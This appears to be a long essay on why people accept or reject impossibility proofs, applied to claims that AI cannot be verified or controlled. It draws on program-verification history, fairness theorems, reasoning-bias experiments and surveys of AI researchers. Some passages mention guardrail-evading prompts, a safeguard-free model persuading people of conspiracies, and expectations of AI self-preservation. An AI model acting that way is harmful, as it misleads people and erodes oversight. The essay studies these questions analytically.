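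They began by describing how mathematicians come to believe a theorem, which happens after colleagues have discussed the proof, simplified it, found other proofs and used the result elsewhere. Before then the proof may well be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group began to reconsider only after a third group supported the Americans.

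De Millo and colleagues thought that verifications of programs could never go through this process, because nobody would want to read thousands of lines of tedious logic. They also had objections that do not depend on anyone's patience:

- People start with an informal idea of what they want, and no formal proof can show that the specification captures it.
- Real specifications are huge and keep changing. Computing the payroll of the French national railway took more than 3,000 pay rates.
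- A proof may make engineers careless. The designers of one programming language left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified.

According to De Millo and colleagues, when a verifier prints "VERIFIED", the programmer knows that the program matches its specification, but not how reliable or safe it is, or what happens when it exceeds its limits. This objection about the scope of proofs still applies to any claim to have proved an AI system safe.

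But the three authors also made an impossibility claim without a theorem to support it. They wrote that for a real program the message "will never read 'VERIFIED'", and they denied that anyone could verify a system large and flexible enough for real work. Harry Lewis was including the paper in a collection of classics, and Lipton (2019) reported in *A Polemical Overreach* that a colleague of Lewis thought it showed "polemical overreach". The criticism seems fair when applied to the impossibility claim.

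The philosopher James Fetzer revived the dispute in 1988 with *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract object, from a program running on a physical machine. A proof can establish what follows from the rules of an abstract machine, but not that a particular chip will obey those rules, because the chip may overheat or contain a manufacturing fault. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, completely guarantee how a program will perform. Ten computer scientists wrote to the magazine to condemn the article and the decision to publish it. Many people who worked on verification already accepted that proofs do not cover faulty hardware, and thought Fetzer was attacking a claim they had never made.

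Customers did not always understand the limits as well as the specialists did. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence researchers designed for uses where a failure could kill people. Its promoters said that its design had been mathematically proved correct, but the formal proof did not extend down to the circuits. A company that had bought rights to the chip sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims in 1991. It went into liquidation before the trial, so the court did not rule on what counts as a proof.

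In 2009 an Australian team settled part of the argument by announcing a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. A computer checked the proof, which ran to about 200,000 lines, so a useful piece of software can be verified even if nobody reads the whole proof. The team also listed its assumptions, including that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, work correctly. Fetzer had said the gap would lie in those assumptions.

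Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) returned to the 1979 paper in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They accepted that people develop proofs and programs through social processes, but denied that formal verification is opposed to those processes. This seems right, since colleagues can discuss a specification and its assumptions even when they leave the proof to a machine. Those who doubted verification were right about what a proof leaves out, but they underestimated how much people would manage to verify.

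### Fairness in risk scores

Researchers accepted the fairness theorems of 2016 and 2017 much faster. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a scoring tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

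Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed why both sides could be right. Chouldechova's version follows from counting. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway is

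p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never flags a reoffender. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
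| Reoffenders the tool misses | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Others whom the tool wrongly flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The score means the same thing in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in the other group. No algorithm can make all three percentages match for these groups while it still makes both kinds of mistake. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for scores with many levels, except when prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

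Sceptics had little to attack. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a table, and the theorem used the quantities that ProPublica and the company were already arguing about. It probably also helped that neither side had to admit its numbers were wrong. The argument moved on to which kind of fairness matters most in a courtroom, which the theorems cannot settle.

"Fairness is impossible" overstates the theorems, however, because they rule out only exact equality, and a court may accept a small difference. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend and 400 of 1,000 in group B, and that the tool flags 450 people in A, of whom 300 reoffend, and 400 in B, of whom 250 reoffend. The groups then differ by at most five percentage points in the share of flagged people who reoffend, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, and the share of reoffenders who are missed.

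- Flagged people who reoffend: 66.7% in A and 62.5% in B.
- Reoffenders the tool misses: 40% in A and 37.5% in B.
- Others whom the tool wrongly flags: 30% in A and 25% in B.

All three differences are at most five percentage points. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues showed that tolerating differences this small often leaves many acceptable models, even when the groups' rates differ moderately. They found such models for five real datasets.

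A tolerance does not always help. With the 50% and 20% rates in the table, a tool that makes that many mistakes cannot bring all three differences within five points. Kleinberg and his co-authors had also proved that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the groups' rates must become nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The exact theorem is therefore a poor guide to what a court can achieve, but it shows the need to measure how far apart the groups' rates are and how accurate the tool is.

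### Warranted and unwarranted resistance

In these cases, resistance was warranted when the objector could name a step, assumption or inference that failed, and others could check it. Hermann named the assumption that averages are additive. Block named the inference from a machine with one trainable layer to machines with several, and Fetzer named the inference from an abstract machine to a physical one. The Cambridge reply to the containment theorem is also this type of objection, because it relies on the difference between arbitrary programs and a particular one.

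Resistance was unwarranted when the objector only disliked the conclusion or offered something the theorem already allowed. An approximate method for trisecting an angle does not contradict Wantzel's proof, and reordering the integers does not contradict Cantor's. Some people who tried to refute Cantor did identify a step they thought was wrong, but the step was sound when checked. Identifying a step doesn't make an objection correct, but it does give the proof's defenders something definite to answer.

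An objector's motives and standing were poor guides to whether the objection was correct. Hermann wanted to save causality, and she was right about von Neumann's proof, while some of the people who were wrong about Cantor's were sensible. Expert agreement was not a reliable guide either, since mathematicians were right to accept Cantor's proof and physicists were wrong to accept von Neumann's. The agreement about Cantor is better evidence because generations of mathematicians have worked through his short argument themselves, whereas many physicists seem to have relied on von Neumann's reputation.

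A justified objection also establishes less than the objector may hope. Hermann reopened the question of whether hidden variables exist, but did not show that they do. Block was right about the scope of the theorems, but he could not train a large network. De Millo and colleagues had good reasons to say that a verified program may still be unsafe, but those reasons did not support the prediction they went on to make.

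These five cases don't show how often sceptics of impossibility proofs are right. They are famous disputes, chosen because they ended differently, and nobody has counted the objections that referees quickly answered or the bad proofs that no one questioned. Hodges's two dozen failed refutations all concern one very well-tested argument, so they don't indicate how likely an objection to a new, little-read proof about AI is to be mistaken.

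## Experiments on why people reject valid arguments

In a historical dispute, it is hard to tell whether someone rejected a proof out of bias or for a good reason, because nobody can rerun the dispute with a different conclusion or author. Experimenters can do something close to this with an argument they already know to be valid or invalid. They change a feature that doesn't affect its validity and count how many people change their answer. None of the experiments described here used an impossibility proof about AI, so applying their results to readers of such proofs is extrapolation, often from students working on problems a few lines long.

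### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it with syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. One of theirs went like this:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
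- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

The argument is valid because, by the first premise, an inexpensive cigarette cannot be addictive. But the conclusion is hard to believe. A second argument uses the same premises to conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Everyone knows this is true, but it does not follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and some inexpensive, non-addictive cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true and the conclusion false.

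Evans and colleagues ran three experiments with 24, 64 and 32 students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most of the students read the premises in a passage of about 80 words that resembled a newspaper article. The researchers told them to assume that everything in it was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who answered "yes".

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
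|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted a believable conclusion equally often whether or not it followed. When logic and belief conflicted, they were right 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments. The bias towards believable conclusions remained when participants saw the premises without the passage, when nobody asked them to explain their answers, and when the instructions repeated that they should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed.

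The people who accepted a valid argument despite its unbelievable conclusion had usually paid attention to the premises. In the second experiment, 48 participants talked through their answers. Of the 29 who accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Evans and colleagues could not be sure whether these remarks showed how people had reached their answers or only how they justified them afterwards. In the third experiment, each participant judged two arguments of this type. About half accepted the second one, whether they had accepted or rejected the first, so the participants did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people.

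Belief bias would affect how readers judge an AI impossibility proof. Someone who finds it absurd that nobody could verify an AI may reject a valid proof without following it, and someone who already believes this may accept an invalid one. The second mistake was more common in these experiments. Participants accepted between 66% and 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and rejected between 38% and 54% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. The comparison is not quite fair, because other people had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point believability scale and the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. The result should still worry advocates of these proofs. For example, Vassilev's argument that some prompts will get past any guardrails has a gap in the middle, and a reader who has seen many chatbots misbehave has little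 reason to look for it.

Psychologists later disagreed about what belief does to reasoning. Suppose that a person calls an argument valid whenever it feels convincing enough to pass some threshold. Their ratings of valid and invalid arguments follow bell curves of the same width, but the average for valid arguments is one standard deviation higher. With a low threshold, the person accepts 98% of the valid arguments and 84% of the invalid ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, they accept 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 points. The person is equally good at telling the arguments apart in both cases, but someone who compared only these differences would think that the person's reasoning had improved.

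Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that believable conclusions mainly lower people's threshold for accepting an argument and do not make them reason worse. Pooled data from 22 studies, with 993 participants, support this on average, but the average may hide differences between people. In one large sample, people who had solved at least one of three trick questions were better at separating valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable than when they were believable, while those who had solved none were not. The difficulty of the argument may also matter. Trippas, Handley and Verde found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones, and a proof about AI is far more complex than any syllogism.

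In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms side by side and had to choose the valid one, and they showed no belief bias. This suggests that people could judge an AI argument with less bias by setting it beside an argument of the same form with a different conclusion. For example, "no procedure can check every program, so nobody can check this AI" has the same form as "no procedure can check every program, so nobody can check this program, which prints 5 and stops". The second conclusion is plainly false, so the form is invalid. The Cambridge reply to the containment theorem used a similar example.

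Disbelief is not always a bias, however. The Plymouth students had to assume that the premises were true, but a reader of an AI proof may doubt them. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are, so

P(all the premises) ≤ P(conclusion)

A reader who thinks the conclusion of a valid proof has a 10% chance of being true cannot consistently give the premises, taken together, more than 10%. The reader can either raise their estimate for the conclusion or lower their estimate for the premises. Lowering the estimate for the premises is reasonable if one of them predicts how future AI systems will behave, but much less reasonable if the only premises are the definitions of a program and of halting. Belief bias is a different mistake, in which the reader denies that the conclusion follows from the premises.

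### The Monty Hall problem

Some people reject a correct answer even after they have read an explanation. Psychologists have studied this most thoroughly with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open another door that has a goat behind it. He opens door 3 and asks whether you want to switch to door 2. Most people think it makes no difference, but switching doubles the chance of winning.

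To see why, compare how probable the host's action is in each case:

- If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the other doors, so he opens door 3 half the time. The probability of this whole sequence is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. The probability is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- If the car is behind door 3, he cannot open it.

The probability that the host opens door 3 is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. If he does, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

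The answer depends on the host's rule. If he had opened one of the other doors at random and revealed a goat, the first two cases would each have a probability of 1/6, and switching would make no difference. So a person who says "50–50" may be giving the right answer to a different problem. Similarly, a sceptic may reject a theorem about all programs because they have one particular program in mind.

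When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem, over 90% of the letters she received disputed it, many from people who described themselves as professors and mathematicians. Lee and Burns (2015), in *Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer*, tested what might have convinced them. They analysed the responses of 120 psychology students in Sydney who did not know the puzzle and had got it wrong. Three groups of 40 students each received the answer in a different way, and every student then rated from 1 to 5 how convinced they were that switching doubles the chance of winning.

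Students who read a two-sentence statement of the answer gave an average conviction rating of 2.18. Those who also saw a diagram of the three possible arrangements averaged 2.80. Those who played 50 simulated rounds, saw how often they had won by switching and by staying, and then read the statement averaged 3.33, only slightly above the middle of the scale. Compared with the statement alone, the diagram raised conviction by about half a standard deviation and the simulation by about one. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between the diagram and the simulation was not.

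Among people given the bare statement, those who were better with numbers tended to be less convinced. Conviction had a correlation of −0.41 with numeracy and −0.44 with scores on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Among students who played the simulation, the correlation with numeracy was close to zero. Readers with technical training may similarly be the hardest to convince by saying "computer scientists have proved this", and should be easier to convince with something they can try. The equivalent for the halting problem is to let the sceptic write a safety checker and then show them the program that defeats it, as Pérez-Acle did with his own gatekeepers. This would support the theorem but wouldn't show that a real AI system resembles the defeating program.

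#### Presentations that help

In a 2018 review of research on the Monty Hall puzzle, Saenen and colleagues describe several changes that lead more people to switch. One is adding doors: with 100 doors, the first choice has only a 1% chance of being right, so people rely on it less. More people also switch when they count cases instead of calculating probabilities, when they imagine being the host, or when the host's choice is recast as a boxing match. In that version, the two boxers the player did not bet on fight each other, and the player may then switch to the winner.

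Another experiment in the review used two versions of the puzzle. In one, the host always reveals a goat. In the other, he does so only when the contestant has already picked the car, so switching always loses. Participants who saw the versions side by side gave more correct answers than those who saw them one after the other. An author could present an AI theorem the same way, with unlimited running time assumed in one column and a time limit in the other. Readers could then see what the assumption contributes and whether it matters for the system they care about.

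In the Monty Hall problem, it is easier to get people to switch doors than to get them to understand why they should. In experiments with more doors, most participants still said that switching and staying had equal chances, although more gave the correct probabilities with 10 or 50 doors than with three. Saenen and colleagues also found no study in which repeated practice with feedback led people to switch every time. In one experiment, participants remembered losing by switching more often than they really had. People switched more readily when a computer had made the first choice for them, apparently because they expected to regret giving up a winning door more if they had picked it themselves. This suggests that a reader who has already taken a public position on AI verification will be harder to persuade than one who has not, though a public position is a much larger commitment than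 a choice of door.

In the best-known attempt to teach the reasoning, *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem* (2003), Krauss and Wang asked participants to take the host's point of view, consider every arrangement, count cases, and ignore which door the host had opened. Of the 34 people who received this version, 38% correctly justified switching, compared with 3% of the 67 who read the standard puzzle. This is a large difference between proportions (Cohen's h = 0.98).

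A 2018 attempt to replicate the result had only 19 usable participants, none of whom gave a correct justification. Kemmann (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, tried again online with 75 usable participants and found an effect size of 0.536. An effect that large would raise the rate from 3% to about 18%, rather than to 38%. Kemmann published the replication himself and judged all the justifications, though without knowing which group each came from. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045). The aids probably help, but most people fail to explain the answer even with all four.

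#### The right answer for the wrong reason

*Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* (Wilcox, 2024) argues that people often know the relevant facts but do not use them. In a control group given the Monty Hall problem, 40 of 50 people correctly said how likely the host was to open the door for each possible location of the prize, yet still judged the two remaining doors equally likely to hide it. A second group of 50 first learned to imagine playing the game many times. In 30 imagined games, the prize is behind each door ten times. If you always pick door A, the host opens door C in five of the games where the prize is behind A, in all ten where it is behind B, and in none where it is behind C. The prize is therefore behind B in ten of the 15 games where the host opens C. After this training, 32% gave the correct probabilities, compared with nobody in the control group.

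The comparison may overstate the benefit of the training, because the people who found the lesson hardest may have been the ones who gave up during it. In the training group, 77% of people finished the experiment, compared with 93% in the control group. Two-thirds of those who stayed in the training group still gave a wrong answer, despite the prospect of a cash bonus.

Wilcox also changes the puzzle slightly. Suppose that you pick door A, and that when the prize is behind it, the host opens door C only 10% of the time. If he does open C, the probability that the prize is behind B is now

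(1/3) / (1/30 + 1/3) = 10/11

People who learned the solution from the diagram of three arrangements would probably still say 2/3. Wilcox concludes that such explanations give the right answer to the original puzzle for the wrong reason. He is a little harsh on the diagram, which correctly shows how often a player who always switches will win. Such a player wins exactly when the first choice was wrong, so the chance is still 2/3 whichever door the host prefers. But the diagram does not explain what to believe after the host opens a particular door.

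Popular accounts of impossibility theorems carry the same risk, as Pérez-Acle's image of the kettle shows. An author can test what readers have understood by changing a condition, as Wilcox did. For example, the author could ask whether a time limit makes the halting problem decidable. It does, and a reader who understands the problem will say so, but one who has only learned the slogan will probably say that the limit changes nothing.

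### Accepting a proof and still wanting to test it

In *Proof and certitude in the development of mathematical thinking* (1982), Efraim Fischbein and Irith Kedem report giving several hundred secondary-school students a short proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The proof factors n³ − n into (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of three, so the product is a multiple of six. Most of the students agreed that the proof was correct, but many also thought that testing more numbers would make them more certain of the result.

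If a proof is correct, further tests cannot reveal an exception. But a student can never be completely sure of having read the proof correctly, and a test might expose a mistake. Keith Weber, Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos argued in 2014 that professional mathematicians, too, become convinced by examples and other people's opinions as well as by proofs. If the students made an error, it was to think that a correct proof covers only the cases somebody has tried.

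A reader of this kind would accept the halting proof and then propose a cleverer checker, or ask to see a real AI system that nobody can verify. The proof already covers the cleverer checker, and applying the proof's construction to it will show where it fails. But a theorem about all programs can't provide an example of a real AI system that nobody can verify, so an advocate would be wrong to treat the request for one as a failure to understand proofs.

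Some readers rely on the author's name instead of testing examples. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) asked undergraduates and research mathematicians to rate how persuasive certain arguments were. Only some participants learned that an eminent mathematician had written the argument. One argument, by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, is that the digits of π must contain a million sevens in a row somewhere, because they seem to behave like random digits. This makes the claim very plausible but does not prove it.

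In some of the experiments, both students and researchers found an argument more persuasive when it came with a famous name. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that the name matters only when people are already unsure about an argument's status. A famous name should therefore do little to persuade readers of the halting proof, which they can check in a few minutes, and more to persuade them of a new argument that a particular AI is uncontrollable. Relying on a name is sensible for someone who cannot check an argument, but the expert may be wrong, as physicists found with von Neumann's argument about hidden variables.

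### Dislike of the source or of the remedy

Ellen thought he saw reactive devaluation in his readers. Psychologists have measured it using proposals from political opponents. In a study from the 1980s by Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and their colleagues, Americans judged a plan for reducing nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% said it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Ifat Maoz and colleagues found in 2002 that Jewish Israelis thought less of a real Israeli peace proposal if they believed Palestinians had written it.

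The source of an arms plan is relevant evidence, because an opponent may know about an advantage that the reader has missed. The source is less relevant to a proof, because the reader can check the steps. Reactive devaluation would predict that an AI engineer rates the same theorem lower when it comes from a campaigner for a ban than when it comes from a colleague. It would also predict that a campaigner rates a proof that an AI company's system is safe lower when it comes from an engineer than when it comes from another campaigner. Removing the writer's name, as some journals do for referees, would prevent both effects, but would also remove information that a reader short of time can reasonably use.

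In *Solution Aversion*, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) studied how people respond to a claim when they dislike what would follow from it. In one experiment, 120 Americans read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, together with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that the temperature would rise at least that much. When it was free-market technology, 55% agreed. These percentages come from only the Republicans among the 120 participants, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 33 points. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers. Another experiment found a similar effect among liberals who read about violent home break-ins, where the unwelcome remedy was looser gun control.

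Solution aversion may be especially relevant to AI impossibility arguments because, if nobody can make an advanced AI safe, the only response seems to be to stop building it. A researcher who has spent years on safety methods, or a reader who hopes that AI will cure diseases, has a reason to wish that an impossibility theorem were false. Campbell and Kay's results suggest that such readers would view the same theorem more favourably if it came with a remedy they could accept, such as the gatekeepers that let through only programs proven safe. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same proof, followed by a call for a ban in one group and a restricted design in the other.

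An honest author cannot choose a remedy only for its appeal, though. If a theorem rules out everything except stopping, offering a more pleasant option would mislead readers. The halting problem and Rice's theorem leave room for restricted systems, so mentioning those systems makes the account more accurate and easier to accept. Solution aversion can also work in reverse, because someone who already wants a ban has a reason to want the theorem to be true and may not check closely whether it justifies the ban.

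Skill with numbers might be expected to protect readers against such wishes. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, reported the opposite. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version it concerned a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

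Many people see that the rash improved in 223 people who used the cream, a large number, and conclude that the cream works. But the rash improved in 75% of the people who used the cream and 84% of those who did not, so patients did better without it. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table comparing crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

More numerate people were better at reading the table about skin cream. They read the table about guns much better when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favoured their side than when it went against them. Among less numerate people the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues suggested that highly numerate people see the tempting wrong answer, accept it if they like it, and do the harder calculation only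 if they don't.

Attempts to reproduce the finding that more numerate people show more political bias when reading data have had mixed results. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) found that politics affected how people read the data, but did not find a larger effect among the more numerate. It is therefore safer to say that skill does not reliably prevent bias than that it makes bias worse. A reader's technical ability does not guarantee a fair reading of an AI impossibility proof, but this evidence does not support the idea that expert critics are especially biased.

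In Lee and Burns's game-show experiment, the more numerate students also resisted a correct answer more strongly, although nobody's politics or career depended on it. The students had been given a surprising claim with almost no argument. Once they could play the game themselves, the more numerate students were no longer more doubtful. An advocate who finds technical readers the most resistant should therefore check the explanation before blaming the readers' motives.

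An advocate also cannot use these studies to identify which critics are biased. The experimenters could call an answer biased because they knew the correct one and could compare groups that differed in a single respect. In a dispute about a new AI argument, an advocate who attributes a critic's rejection to belief bias or solution aversion assumes that the argument is valid, which is what the critic disputes. Even if the critic has a motive, the objection may be right, as Hermann's was. Ellen and Yampolskiy attributed some of their critics' doubts to bias, but they still needed to answer those doubts.

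### Long explanations and tailored conversations

Ellen and Landry also blamed inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in a 2007 blog post, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He suggested that people evolved in small groups whose members knew mostly the same things, so they expect to explain anything in a step or two. When a speaker skips the earlier steps, the conclusion seems crazy to the listener, and the speaker thinks the listener is being obtuse.

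Yudkowsky's concept of inferential distance describes many conversations about AI well, but it comes from an online forum and is not a measured effect. He reported no experiment, and his evolutionary explanation is a guess. There is no agreed way to count the steps, so an advocate can always blame a failed explanation on too great a distance. A proper test would fix the steps in advance, teach some readers the early ones, and check whether they followed the rest of the proof better than other readers did. If the concept is right, an engineer who has worked through the halting problem should find it easier to judge a claim about AI verification, whether by accepting it or by seeing exactly where it goes wrong.

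For her 1990 doctoral thesis, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of familiar songs on a table for a listener. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the tune in their head and forgets that the listener hears only knocking. Advocates who have thought about an argument for years and sceptics who think that "but computers are finite" settles the matter probably both overestimate the clarity of their arguments in the same way.

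One way to persuade sceptics is to ask them to explain their objections and then respond to those. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this approach in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model, and it was still lower two months later. Roughly a quarter of the believers ended up less than half convinced. These results conflict with the view that people who firmly believe conspiracy theories never respond to evidence.

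Later experiments tested why the conversations changed people's minds. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the effect depended on facts and evidence, since the model largely failed when told to persuade people without them. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so a belief that machines are neutral does not seem to explain the effect.

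These results suggest that a sceptic of an AI impossibility proof would respond better to an answer to their own objection than to another summary of the whole argument. Someone who objects that real computers have finite memory needs the theorem about time and memory limits, while someone who objects that engineers choose their programs needs evidence about the programs engineers actually choose. Ellen's one-to-one conversations took a similar form, and he reports that they sometimes worked. His task was harder than the language model's, because the model could draw on a large body of published evidence against each conspiracy theory. A tailored conversation can explain a proof, but it cannot fill a scope gap, because nobody has comparable evidence that a future AI will be impossible to control.

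Conversations can also lead people to believe falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, was about as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it, depending on its instructions. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the change. The model was much less effective at promoting the theories when instructed to use only accurate information. An advocate of an AI impossibility argument could accept a similar rule and let a sceptic check every claim before the next step relies on it.

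## What surveys, debates and incidents show about changing minds

Laboratory experiments on reasoning mostly use problems with known answers. Other researchers have asked people about real arguments for AI risk, often both before and after people heard or read the arguments. Most of these studies measured how dangerous people think AI is, not whether they think anyone can control it, so they are only indirect evidence about impossibility claims.

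### Machine-learning researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, counted the most common answers. One question was about the argument that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

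The researchers disagreed about whether this argument is valid. Some of those who rejected it expected the normal course of AI development to solve the problem, or expected developers to catch faults in testing. Others said that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment does not have to be perfect. A theorem that rules out perfect guarantees does not answer that last objection, because the researchers who raised it never thought such a guarantee was necessary.

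Five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect on beliefs does not necessarily mean more concern. Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. The share would probably be lower across the whole group, since Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Gates also noted that few people had answered the invitations, which biased the sample towards friendly people.

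Thirty researchers said at some point that nobody would ever build AGI, although nine of them also estimated when it might arrive. Someone who thinks AGI will never exist has little reason to care about a proof that nobody could control it.

Gates and Collin Burns then tested written and recorded introductions to AI safety in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Twenty-eight researchers who had written conference papers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favourite was a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher. They tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which were popular in effective altruism, a movement that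 has funded much AI safety research. They often complained that the material was too philosophical, too speculative or too focused on existential risk, and that it lacked empirical evidence.

Several readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, so researchers may have liked them because there was little to disagree with. One reader suggested asking participants how much each text had changed their minds, and another suggested swapping the authors' names to measure the influence of status. Gates agreed that the materials differed in content as well as presentation. The study therefore shows what these researchers enjoyed and accepted, but not what persuaded them. An impossibility theorem might do better than the philosophical essays because it is technical, but an advocate who uses it to draw conclusions about a future superintelligence would probably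 face the same complaint about speculation.

#### Field's survey of experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the most direct test of written arguments on experts. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with research or professional experience in AI, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

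Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster thought future AIs would be tools without goals, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People in the other expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. This division affects how people receive impossibility arguments. For example, the containment theorem assumes a machine that might take harmful actions in the world, and someone who pictures a passive tool may reject that assumption before reaching the proof.

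But the clusters did not divide everyone neatly, because an expert can think that advocates exaggerate and still want more safety research. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

People who knew more AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. This could be true of some people, but worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety, and safety researchers know the terms because of their work.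 The relationship can also be weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of its variation.

The abstract also understates how much the experts knew. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

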